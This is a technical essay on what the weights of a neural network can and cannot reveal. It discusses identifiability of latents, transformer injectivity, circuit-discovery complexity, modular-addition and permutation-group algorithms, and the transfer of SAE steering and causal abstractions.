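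Training shapes the weights, so a researcher who has a network but not its training data can learn something about those data from the weights. But apart from what the designers built in, information about the latents can reach the weights only through the training inputs and labels, so the weights can't contain more of it than the training set does. Labels can shrink the equivalence class, but only under an assumption about how the labels depend on the latents, which the weights don't supply.

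### A network with nothing to hide

Let z be two independent standard Gaussian latents, and let

$$x = z, \qquad h = (2x_1,\, x_2), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1).$$

If we know the weights, we can recover the input exactly from h, since x₁ = h₁/2 and x₂ = h₂. We can also see that the network uses only x₁ to compute its output, which is 2x₁ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Overwriting h₂ with any number does not change the output.

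Now suppose that the world's latents are z′, which is z rotated by 45 degrees and so has the same distribution. Undoing the rotation gives

$$x_1 = \frac{z_1' + z_2'}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z_2' - z_1'}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,(z_1' + z_2')\big).$$

| Input x | Activations h | Output y | Latents if the world is unrotated | Latents if the world is rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
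| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The input, activations and output are the same in the unrotated and rotated worlds. But the claim that the network uses one latent and ignores the other is true only in the unrotated world, because in the rotated world the output depends equally on both latents.

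For example, x₁ and x₂ might be people's scores on a verbal test and a maths test. People may differ in two separate abilities, one for each test, or in overall ability and how far they lean towards verbal work. The network responds to the verbal score in either case. We can't tell from the weights whether that score reflects one basic trait or a blend of two, because that is a fact about people.

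If the latents were not Gaussian, linear independent component analysis could distinguish the two worlds. But it uses only samples of x, so someone without the weights could do it just as well.

### Checking that the network loses nothing

White-box access does help with premises about f. The theorems usually require f∘g to be one-to-one on the latents. This can fail if either g or f loses information, and we can use the weights to check whether f does.

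*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers are almost always *injective*, meaning that any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, so no information about the prompt is lost. Under mild conditions, this holds with probability 1 if we draw the starting weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and train by gradient descent for any finite number of steps.

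A network with two weights shows the idea behind the proof. Let a prompt be a pair of numbers (s₁, s₂), and let the activation be h = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. The prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same activation only if w₁ + 2w₂ = 2w₁ + w₂, which means w₁ = w₂. Such weights form a line in the plane, and a random draw has probability 0 of landing on it.

For a transformer, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a far more complicated function of the weights, but it is *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals its own power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that almost all settings do. If the prompts differ before the last token, for example, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that make an attention head attend to the first token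 where they differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once. They also show that a training step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

You can still build a network that confuses prompts, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. Similarly, the two-neuron XOR network from earlier can't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0) because we gave its inputs equal weights. The proof also requires smooth activation functions. ReLU turns every negative number into exactly 0, so it can merge inputs for a whole region of weights.

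Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several language models and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. But rounding can make the activations of different prompts identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions with 8 bits per activation but a modest number with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

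Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from one layer's activations. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activations at the first position, then does the same for the second token, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens given to GPT-2 small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The activations at the last position alone also determine the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats prompt recovery as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute.

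This guarantee covers only activations that some prompt produces. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, because several of their operations map many different vectors to the same output. After an intervention, the activations may not correspond to any prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues seem right to conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. Their claim that injectivity gives a sound foundation for probing and causal analysis is more doubtful. An untrained transformer is injective too, so injectivity is no evidence that a network has organised its activations by latent or that it uses any of those latents. Injectivity also means that some function can decode any property of the prompt from a layer's full activations, so a probe's result is informative only if we limit the probe's complexity.

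Injectivity also can't restore information that g has lost. "She was cold" might describe a woman's temperature or her manner, and although the activations determine the sentence, they don't determine which was true.

### Choosing inputs is not choosing latents

With white-box access, a researcher can run the network on any input, including inputs that never occur in the world. In the Gaussian example, the researcher can raise x₁ from 1 to 2 and leave x₂ at 0. This raises one latent by 1 in the unrotated world and both latents by 0.71 in the rotated world.

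The theorems that use interventions require changing one latent at a time, which we can't do without knowing something about g. People often do. For example, anyone who writes English can write two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. This gives the writer control over one latent, but that control comes from knowing English and doesn't require the weights.

Researchers who generate their own data, for example with a program that draws coloured shapes, know g and know z for every picture. They can compute f∘g directly, so they can answer the world-latent question by calculating whether z is a function of h and how complicated that function is. They can also tell from the source code which of two equivalent sets of latents a program uses. For example, a program that samples z and copies it to x has different code from one that samples z′ and rotates it, even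 though their outputs have the same distribution.

Synthetic data are useful for checking whether a method recovers latents when a theorem's premises hold. But they aren't evidence that the premises hold for photographs or ordinary text, because the premises hold on synthetic data only if whoever wrote the program that generated the data designed it that way.

### For internal variables, the choice of description is open

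Recovering a network's own variables involves no counterpart to the unknown g, because the network is a causal model and the researcher knows every node and rule in it. So if two accounts of those variables both pass a test, the reason is not that part of the network is hidden.

In the Gaussian example, one account uses a variable V equal to h₁, and outputs V if V is positive and 0 otherwise. Another uses a variable W equal to max(0, h₁), and outputs W. Both accounts predict the network's output correctly for every input and every value we write into h₁, so both meet even the strict definition of causal abstraction, and testing more inputs would not favour either.

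A further criterion can decide between V and W. W is the better choice if we want the account that makes the fewest distinctions, because it treats all negative values alike. But we need V to predict what happens after someone replaces the final ReLU with another function.

If researchers have tested an account on only a sample of inputs and interventions, more data can still show that it is false. But once the account has passed every intervention that a criterion covers, only a different criterion can exclude it. For example, we could require the account to hold when we swap several variables at once, or allow only linear alignment maps.

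A statistician choosing between z and z′ doesn't have this freedom, because adopting a rule that prefers z would not make it any more likely that people have two separate abilities. A stricter criterion for internal variables is legitimate because it specifies what we want from a description. We still have to justify the criterion by what the explanation is for, since without that justification the answer is unique only because we excluded the alternatives.

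| | World latents | Internal variables |
|---|---|---|
| What the weights settle | the step from input to activations | every node and rule |
| What remains open | how the world produced the input | which description to prefer |
| Effect of more inputs | may help, but cannot separate equivalent latents | may expose false accounts, but cannot separate accounts that always agree |
| What shrinks the class | assumptions about the world, or richer data from it | a stricter criterion |

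### Different weights with the same function

Researchers also ask whether a network's weights are identifiable. Suppose we change the example so that h₁ = x₁ and y = 2·ReLU(h₁). For x₁ = 3, h₁ is now 3 instead of 6, but the output is 6 in both networks. In any ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged.

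Because of these *weight symmetries*, inputs and outputs alone can't determine a network's weights, so someone who tries to copy the network by querying it can recover them only up to these changes. This ambiguity is between networks that compute the same function. A white-box researcher already knows which network they have, but still has to choose between V and W. The symmetries also suggest a way to check an explanation of a network. If rescaling a neuron would change the explanation, the explanation probably depends on arbitrary units.

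### Knowing everything and computing little

Having all the weights doesn't mean we can work out everything that follows from them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in simple feedforward networks. One problem is deciding whether a network contains a *sufficient circuit* of at most a given size. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output after we delete the rest.

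Even for a single input, this problem is NP-complete. All known algorithms for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and even 40 neurons have about a trillion subsets. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder. It remains hard for shallow networks, and approximating the smallest circuit is hard too. Counting the sufficient circuits, which would tell us whether there is only one, is also intractable in general.

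An easier problem is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that we know it needs. We can start with the whole network and delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the neuron whose deletion caused the change. This method is fast, but the circuit may include many neurons it doesn't need, and deleting neurons in a different order may give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods succeed because they solve this easier problem, which would also explain why their results vary so much.

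These are worst-case results, so trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. For single inputs, one can also translate several of the problems into logic puzzles for which good software exists.

For large models, the amount of computation the search needs may be a more serious obstacle than the choice of criterion. But this is a separate problem from whether the answer is unique. The product of two large primes has only one prime factorisation, even if nobody can compute it. With a faster computer, we could find more of the circuits that meet a criterion, but we still couldn't determine whether the world's latents are z or z′, or whether to describe the network with V or W.

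### Ground truth relative to the available tests

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues would object to the idea that one of z and z′ must be the true set of latents. They prefer to ask what an interpreter can discover with the interactions available to them. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look alike and weigh the same, and you need a magnet to tell them apart. Likewise, two representations that behave identically under every available interaction are equivalent for our purposes. On this view, identifiability concerns which structure we can recover, not which hidden entities exist.

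For someone who can only collect test scores, z and z′ are then the same answer in different coordinates. A teacher can also give lessons and see which scores change. If maths lessons raise the maths score and leave the verbal score alone, two separate abilities are the simpler explanation. Otherwise the lessons must have changed both overall ability and the leaning towards verbal work by amounts that exactly cancel in the verbal score.

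This reading of "ground truth" keeps the two questions distinct, because white-box access lets us interact with the network in any way, but not with the people who took the tests. It also makes sense of V and W. They are equivalent if we only overwrite activations, but not if we also replace the final ReLU, because W doesn't contain enough information to predict the result.

Its drawback is that what counts as the truth changes whenever someone invents a new instrument. It wouldn't justify testing an explanation only in convenient conditions, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues don't use it that way, since they are mainly concerned with findings that fail in new conditions. The relevant tests should therefore include the situations in which people will rely on the explanation.

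### Clocks and pizzas

Small arithmetic tasks are a good test of this because the inputs are the latents, and researchers know all the weights and can try every input. If only the choice of description remains open, researchers should still be able to disagree about the algorithm, and collecting more data should not resolve the disagreement.

The best-studied task is *modular addition*, which is how we add hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In general, a network receives a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by some number p. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that other networks use the same circle differently.

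Both algorithms begin by turning a into the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, and doing the same for b. The *clock* then multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. Its score for each possible answer c is cos w(a + b − c), which is largest for the right answer.

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives

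$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

This average lies inside the circle, at half the required angle or directly opposite it. Doubling the angle gives the right direction in either case. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1:

| Sum | Angles | Length of average | Angle of average | Doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 0°, 30° | 0.97 | 15° | 30° | 1 |
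| 8 + 5 | 240°, 150° | 0.71 | 195° | 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 300°, 90° | 0.26 | 15° | 30° | 1 |
| 9 + 3 | 270°, 90° | 0 | none | none | none |

The pizza's score for c is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the average, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor shrinks as a and b get farther apart on the circle, so the scores for different c differ less. When a and b are exactly opposite, the factor is zero and the method fails. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because different pairs are far apart on each circle.

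Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply, and the other had constant attention, which can only average. The score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and much less in the other network.

They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's vector. An average treats the two inputs alike, so changing either one should have the same effect. In a product, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The similarity of the two effects was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula explained about 75%.

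So the clock, at 75%, is another false account with a fairly good score, this time of the constant-attention network. The researchers could reject it without choosing a criterion, because the two algorithms predict different scores and the researchers could compute the scores for every input.

In their pizza account, Zhong and colleagues ran a block of neurons on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but they didn't explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives an explanation in which the neurons together approximate an integral. "This block doubles the angle" and "this block adds up the terms of an integral" describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Testing more inputs couldn't have led from the first description to the second, because the earlier check had already used every input.

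### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm with the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us reconstruct a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

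This decomposition doesn't work for a prime such as 59, but a network can do something similar with waves. If p = 7, the wave cos(2π·2i/7) is positive only when i is 3, 0 or 4, and cos(2πi/7) is positive only when i is 6, 0 or 1. If both are positive, i must be 0. Neurons with shifted waves can test for the other answers in the same way. McCracken and colleagues call each set of numbers where a wave is positive an *approximate coset*, and their algorithm finds the answer by combining several sets that contain it. They show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and they found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

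Their account is coarser, so it is compatible with the clock in one network and the pizza in another. It is useful for learning what networks trained on this task have in common, but predicting which sums will be difficult for a network also requires knowing whether its scores depend on a − b. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" depends on how much detail we want, which the weights don't determine.

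Later work also blurs the original contrast. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that the activations of a clock network form the same filled disc as those of a pizza network, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of their variance. The clock network's scores also depended on a − b, although a perfect clock's would not. When a network kept the two input vectors side by side instead of adding them, its activations formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock formula may therefore describe clock networks less exactly than researchers had thought.

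The circle has held up better. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that study after study has found it, both in the vectors for the inputs and in the last layer's weights. So researchers who agree on how a network arranges its latents can still dispute how it uses them.

### Representations, cosets and proofs

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about networks that multiply permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and the product of two permutations is the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects and so 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply, few enough for a computer to check them all in seconds.

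In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that these networks use *representations*. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

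where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is largest when c = ab.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. In this account, the neurons sort permutations into *cosets*, and the network never multiplies matrices. Cosets are classes of equal size whose members share some property. For example, the 120 permutations fall into five classes according to where they send the object in position 1.

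One neuron might test whether a product moves the object in position 1 to position 5. Suppose the permutation we apply first moves this object to position m, and the other permutation moves the object in position n to position 5. The product does what the neuron tests for exactly when m = n. So the network can give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and have the neuron compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v_n - v_m).$$

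If m = n, this is 0. If it is positive, the product doesn't move the object to position 5, and the neuron raises the scores of the other answers. If m and n differ but v_n − v_m is negative, ReLU turns it into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers these cases. Testing all 25 pairs of starting and final positions identifies the product.

The two groups had all the weights and every possible input. Stander and colleagues trained 128 of these networks and another 100 on permutations of six objects, and found that nearly all the neurons followed cosets. They couldn't find evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except for the one-number representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even. Most of the other evidence for the representation account fitted cosets equally well. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the networks' average loss fell from about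 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts an improvement because |v_n − v_m| is 0 only when m = n, so one neuron is now enough.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account described something real about individual neurons but left out how the neurons combine. The missing piece was a small set B of vectors that the matrices ρ only rearrange. In many of the networks, the score for c is a sum of terms of the form

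$$-\sum_{u,v \in B} u^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t^{\top}(u-v)\big),$$

for some fixed vector t. It depends on a, b and c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which leaves every object in place exactly when c = ab.

This explains why networks learn one of two representations far more often than the other even though both use matrices of the same size, which had puzzled researchers. The smallest set B has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the other. The network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in B, so the common representation takes 25 neurons and the other takes 100.

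Wu and colleagues then used a stricter criterion than an intervention test. If we understand a network, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find how far the idealised network's score for the right answer is above all the others.
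3. Find a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must be right on all of these.

The formula depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so step 2 needs just one run of the idealised network. Across 100 networks, the procedure took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and almost nothing for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the formula. The proofs they built from the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

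They also repeated the coset group's interventions on a network they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. So the interventions could have refuted the account, but their results give it little support. A failed proof isn't strong evidence against an explanation, however. The coset account is partly right, and a weak guarantee may come from translating an explanation badly into a proof.

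This history only partly supports the idea that what remains open is the choice of description. More data didn't resolve the dispute, and a stricter criterion exposed what both accounts lacked. But the rival researchers had each missed structure in weights that were available from the start, so they weren't just choosing between descriptions of a network they fully understood. A tight proof also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since another idealised network might give an equally good guarantee. For about half of the 100 networks, the best available explanation gave almost no guarantee, although a computer could check all 14,400 products in about two seconds.

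## When the world's latents and the network's variables coincide

In the arithmetic networks, everyone agreed on the world latents, and the dispute was about the variables the networks computed from them. Sometimes a world latent is also one of the network's variables. In the Pythia-1b control experiment, for instance, the subject's number both helped generate the sentence and determined the verb, so finding that latent in the activations would also have meant finding one of the model's variables.

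The definitions of world latents and network variables don't guarantee that the two coincide. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a "feature" in mechanistic interpretability may be a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or a node in a circuit, but it is always something inside the model that a researcher can intervene on. Causal representation learning, which has produced many of the theorems about world latents, instead assumes that latents generated the data.

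### Four premises

Suppose a probe can decode an object's colour from a layer. To conclude that colour is also one of the network's internal variables, we need four premises:

1. The task needs colour. Some inputs that differ only in colour have different right answers.
2. The network keeps colour separable. Some part of the layer's activations changes with colour and not with the other latents.
3. Later layers read that part separately. Overwriting it changes the output just as repainting the object would.
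4. No cheaper substitute exists. The network can't get the right answers in training by using something else.

If the task is only to report shape, the network doesn't need colour. A layer might still store colour in a separate neuron, as in the earlier network that stored two latents and copied one to the output.

The two-neuron XOR network shows how separability can fail. If its inputs are colour and shape, the task depends on both, but a red circle and a blue square produce the same activations, so neither the colour latent nor the shape latent can be a variable in its layer.

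Later layers can fail to read a latent separately even when a neuron carries nothing else. Suppose a network has to report colour c and shape s as two outputs, and its layer stores colour twice:

$$h = (c, s, c), \qquad y_{\text{colour}} = h_1, \qquad y_{\text{shape}} = h_2 + h_1 - h_3.$$

Both outputs are right for every picture, because h₁ and h₃ cancel. But if we run the network on a blue circle and overwrite h₁ with 1, the activations become (1, 0, 0) and both outputs become 1, which is the correct output for a red square. To get the output for a red circle, we have to overwrite h₁ and h₃ together.

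If a factory paints every square red and every circle blue, a network trained on photographs of its products to recognise squares may learn to check only the colour. A probe for shape would be perfect on these photographs, and swapping the part of the activations it reads would change the output as expected. We would need to test the network on a blue square or a red circle to discover that its variable is colour. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) similarly concludes from mechanistic interpretability that training a model only to predict does not reliably recover the underlying structure.

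The premises need different kinds of evidence. The task definition shows whether the task requires colour, labels help to show whether colour is separable, and unusual inputs can reveal a substitute for it. But only interventions, or an equivalent analysis of the weights, can show whether later layers read colour separately, and doing that is most of the work of showing that colour is an internal variable. So relying on these premises doesn't let a probe replace an intervention. Knowing the world latents helps by giving us good candidates to test.

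Inferring a world latent from a network's variable also needs care. The Othello model seems to use "mine" and "theirs", but these are products of two simpler latents, a disc's colour and whose turn it is.

### Isolating a concept and controlling it

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how often a feature that isolates a concept also controls only that concept. They used sentences from an artificial grammar, 382,459 for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence had labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could also make positive sentiment and the science domain occur together by repeating some sentences more often. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with linear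 probes for comparison.

The probes matched the labels better than any SAE until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. To find out where the SAEs fell short, Mueller and colleagues measured *disentanglement*, which is high if each entry predicts only one concept. If Rᵢⱼ is the share of entry i's predictive importance that belongs to concept j, its disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij},$$

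with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. This is 1 for an entry that predicts a single concept and 0 for one that predicts them all equally. *Completeness* uses the same formula with the roles reversed, so it is high if each concept depends on only one entry.

The SAEs scored high on disentanglement, since most entries concerned one concept, but low on completeness, since each concept involved many entries. A probe generally stopped improving after about ten entries.

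High disentanglement suggests that changing an entry should affect its own concept and little else. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the entry that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer then measured how far the log-odds of every value had moved. They defined the *selectivity* of an entry as

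$$\frac{\lvert\text{change in the intended value}\rvert}{\sum \lvert\text{changes in the values of other concepts}\rvert}.$$

*Independence* compares the same intended change with the changes in that value when they steered the entries for other concepts. On either measure, a score of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones put together. With a correlation of 0.1 between the two concepts, the average scores were:

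| SAE | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ReLU) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The side effects of an entry with a selectivity of 0.29 add up to more than three times its intended effect, but each sum covers seven to nine values, so no single side effect need be as large as the intended one. Some concepts did better, and the best independence score was 1.67, for a sparse shift autoencoder on Gemma. Raising the correlation to 0.9 had no consistent effect on the averages.

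Steering two entries at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the entries barely interacted even though each affected several concepts.

The network that stores colour twice behaves the same way. Each neuron concerns one latent, colour involves two neurons, and the effects of separate edits add up. Yet overwriting one colour neuron changes the reported shape. Mueller and colleagues expected splitting a concept across entries to make steering miss its target, but didn't expect it to affect other concepts. The toy network shows that splitting can also cause such side effects, though Mueller and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that this happened in Pythia and Gemma.

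Other explanations are possible. Setting an entry to five times its maximum produces activations well outside the usual range, and gentler edits might have had fewer side effects. The entries that best detect a concept in the input may also be the wrong ones to edit. Mueller and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dana Arad and others that found almost no overlap between features that detect a concept and features that control it in the output. The scores also depend on what a probe could decode from the last layer after an edit, which is only a proxy for how the model's text would change.

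### Changes of coordinates that keep a concept's meaning

If a concept involves several coordinates, we can edit them together as a *block*. Some theorems about world latents guarantee only *block identifiability*, which means that each group of latents can be recovered as a whole, but the order of the groups and the coordinates inside them remain undetermined. Two trained models may therefore describe the same block in different coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues ask whether an edit to a block still means the same thing when its coordinates change.

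They treat the learned coordinates as variables in a causal model and assume a constructive abstraction in which each high-level concept has its own block. Their result does not depend on these concepts matching the factors that generated the data.

Let T be any invertible change of coordinates. Afterwards, we want to be able to compute each concept from its own group of coordinates, and to set a concept by writing fixed values into that group. Zaghw and colleagues prove that T preserves this structure for *every* abstraction built on the blocks exactly when

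$$T = \sigma \circ D, \qquad D = \big(D^{(1)}, \dots, D^{(B)}\big),$$

where each D⁽ᵇ⁾ is an invertible change within block b, and σ only reorders coordinates. We also have to update our record of which coordinates belong to which concept.

These changes are safe because we can still compute each concept from the new coordinates by undoing the reordering, undoing the change within the concept's block, and applying the original rule. To show that no other change is always safe, Zaghw and colleagues consider an abstraction in which each concept is the complete value of its block. If T preserves this abstraction, we can compute each original block from its own group of new coordinates, so T can't have mixed the blocks.

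Their counterexample has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 and each a block of its own. We can take them to be colour and shape. The change of coordinates is

$$T(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 \oplus x_2,\; x_2),$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Calling the new coordinates y₁ and y₂, we can recover colour as y₁ ⊕ y₂, so T loses no information. But consider what happens when we set colour to blue:

| Picture | Colour and shape (x₁, x₂) | New coordinates (y₁, y₂) | New coordinates after setting colour to blue |
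|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the original coordinates, the edit writes 0 into x₁, but in the new ones it copies y₂ into y₁, so the value it writes depends on the picture. Reading the colour also requires both new coordinates, one of which is already needed for shape.

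The same problem can arise when a theorem recovers latents only up to an invertible linear map. But block identifiability lets us carry an edit from one set of coordinates to another if the abstraction was already correct and we edit whole blocks.

A change outside the class must break at least one abstraction, but it can leave a particular one intact. Suppose the blocks are (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), the concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄, and the change of coordinates is

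$$T(x) = (x_1 \oplus x_3,\; x_2 \oplus x_3,\; x_3,\; x_4).$$

This mixes x₃ into both coordinates of the other block. Combining those two coordinates with ⊕ cancels the two copies of x₃ and leaves the first concept, x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the concept still depends only on the first two coordinates. A translated edit now involves x₃, since setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 becomes copying y₃ into both y₁ and y₂. But the concept is 0 whatever y₃ is, so we could equally well set y₁ and y₂ to 0. If the concept were x₁ alone, x₃ would not cancel, and we would need y₃ from the other block to compute the concept.

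### Transferring an edit between models

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with autoencoders trained on synthetic data. The generator draws four independent numbers between −1 and 1, s₁, u₁, s₂ and u₂. It expands each pair (s, u) into (s, u, s², su, u²) and mixes the results into ten observed numbers. Each autoencoder compresses the ten numbers into two blocks of two, decodes the blocks separately and adds the outputs. The abstraction has only two concepts, s₁ and s₂.

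The experiment transfers an edit from a reference autoencoder to another one, trained from a different random start:

1. Use labelled examples to find which reference block predicts the concept, and fit a formula π(x) = w·x + k to it.
2. To give the concept a new value s\*, move the block x by the smallest amount that makes the formula equal s\*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \frac{s^* - \pi(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

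3. Encode the same unlabelled data with both autoencoders, and fit a map from each reference block to its counterpart.
4. Apply this map to the edited block, put the result into the second autoencoder's encoding, and decode it.

Many values of the block give the same value of the concept, and moving the block as little as possible is a convenient way to choose among them. The researchers then compared the decoded output with what the generator would have produced if only that concept had changed. Their normalised error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for always guessing the average.

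They trained ten autoencoders besides the reference and kept the four with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01. The other six had errors of about 0.10. In those four, the transferred edits had errors between 0.009 and 0.012 across 5,000 edits for each concept. Ordinary reconstructions already had errors of about 0.008, so editing and transferring added little.

The design helped because rebuilding the data requires all four numbers, none of them can substitute for another since they are independent, and the decoder reads the two blocks through separate branches. The only condition that depended on training was that the network would keep the two pairs of numbers in separate blocks. Zaghw and colleagues dropped the six poor autoencoders before testing any edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether edits would transfer between less successful models.

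Both the theorem and the experiment also rely on information that researchers usually lack. The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given. In the experiment, the architecture fixed the blocks, and labels linked them to the concepts. Zaghw and colleagues say that a main open problem is how to recover the blocks and the abstraction under explicit assumptions. They also want to extend the theorem to approximate abstractions, which are probably the most we can expect in a real network.

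### Discovering the abstraction

One approach is to look for a coarse causal model of the world. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) use pairs of observations made before and after a random intervention, without knowing which latents it changed. Brehmer and colleagues (2022) showed that such pairs can identify the latent causal model if interventions can target every latent individually. In many systems they can't, so Li and colleagues allow interventions on arbitrary groups of latents and calculate how detailed a model the pairs can identify.

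For example, if every intervention that changes a room's temperature also changes its humidity, we may have to treat the two as one variable.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, start from low-level measurements, such as the activations of a network's neurons, and try to learn the high-level variables without first proposing an algorithm. They assume that neurons affect one another only through a small number of *factors*. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if neuron i affects neuron j, Qᵢₖ be 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and Rⱼₖ be 1 if factor k feeds neuron j. Then

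$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_k \big(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\big),$$

so neuron i affects neuron j exactly when at least one factor connects them. Saulus and colleagues prove that if this holds, a causal model containing only the factors is an abstraction of the model containing only the neurons. Unlike a constructive abstraction, theirs allows a neuron to contribute to more than one high-level variable.

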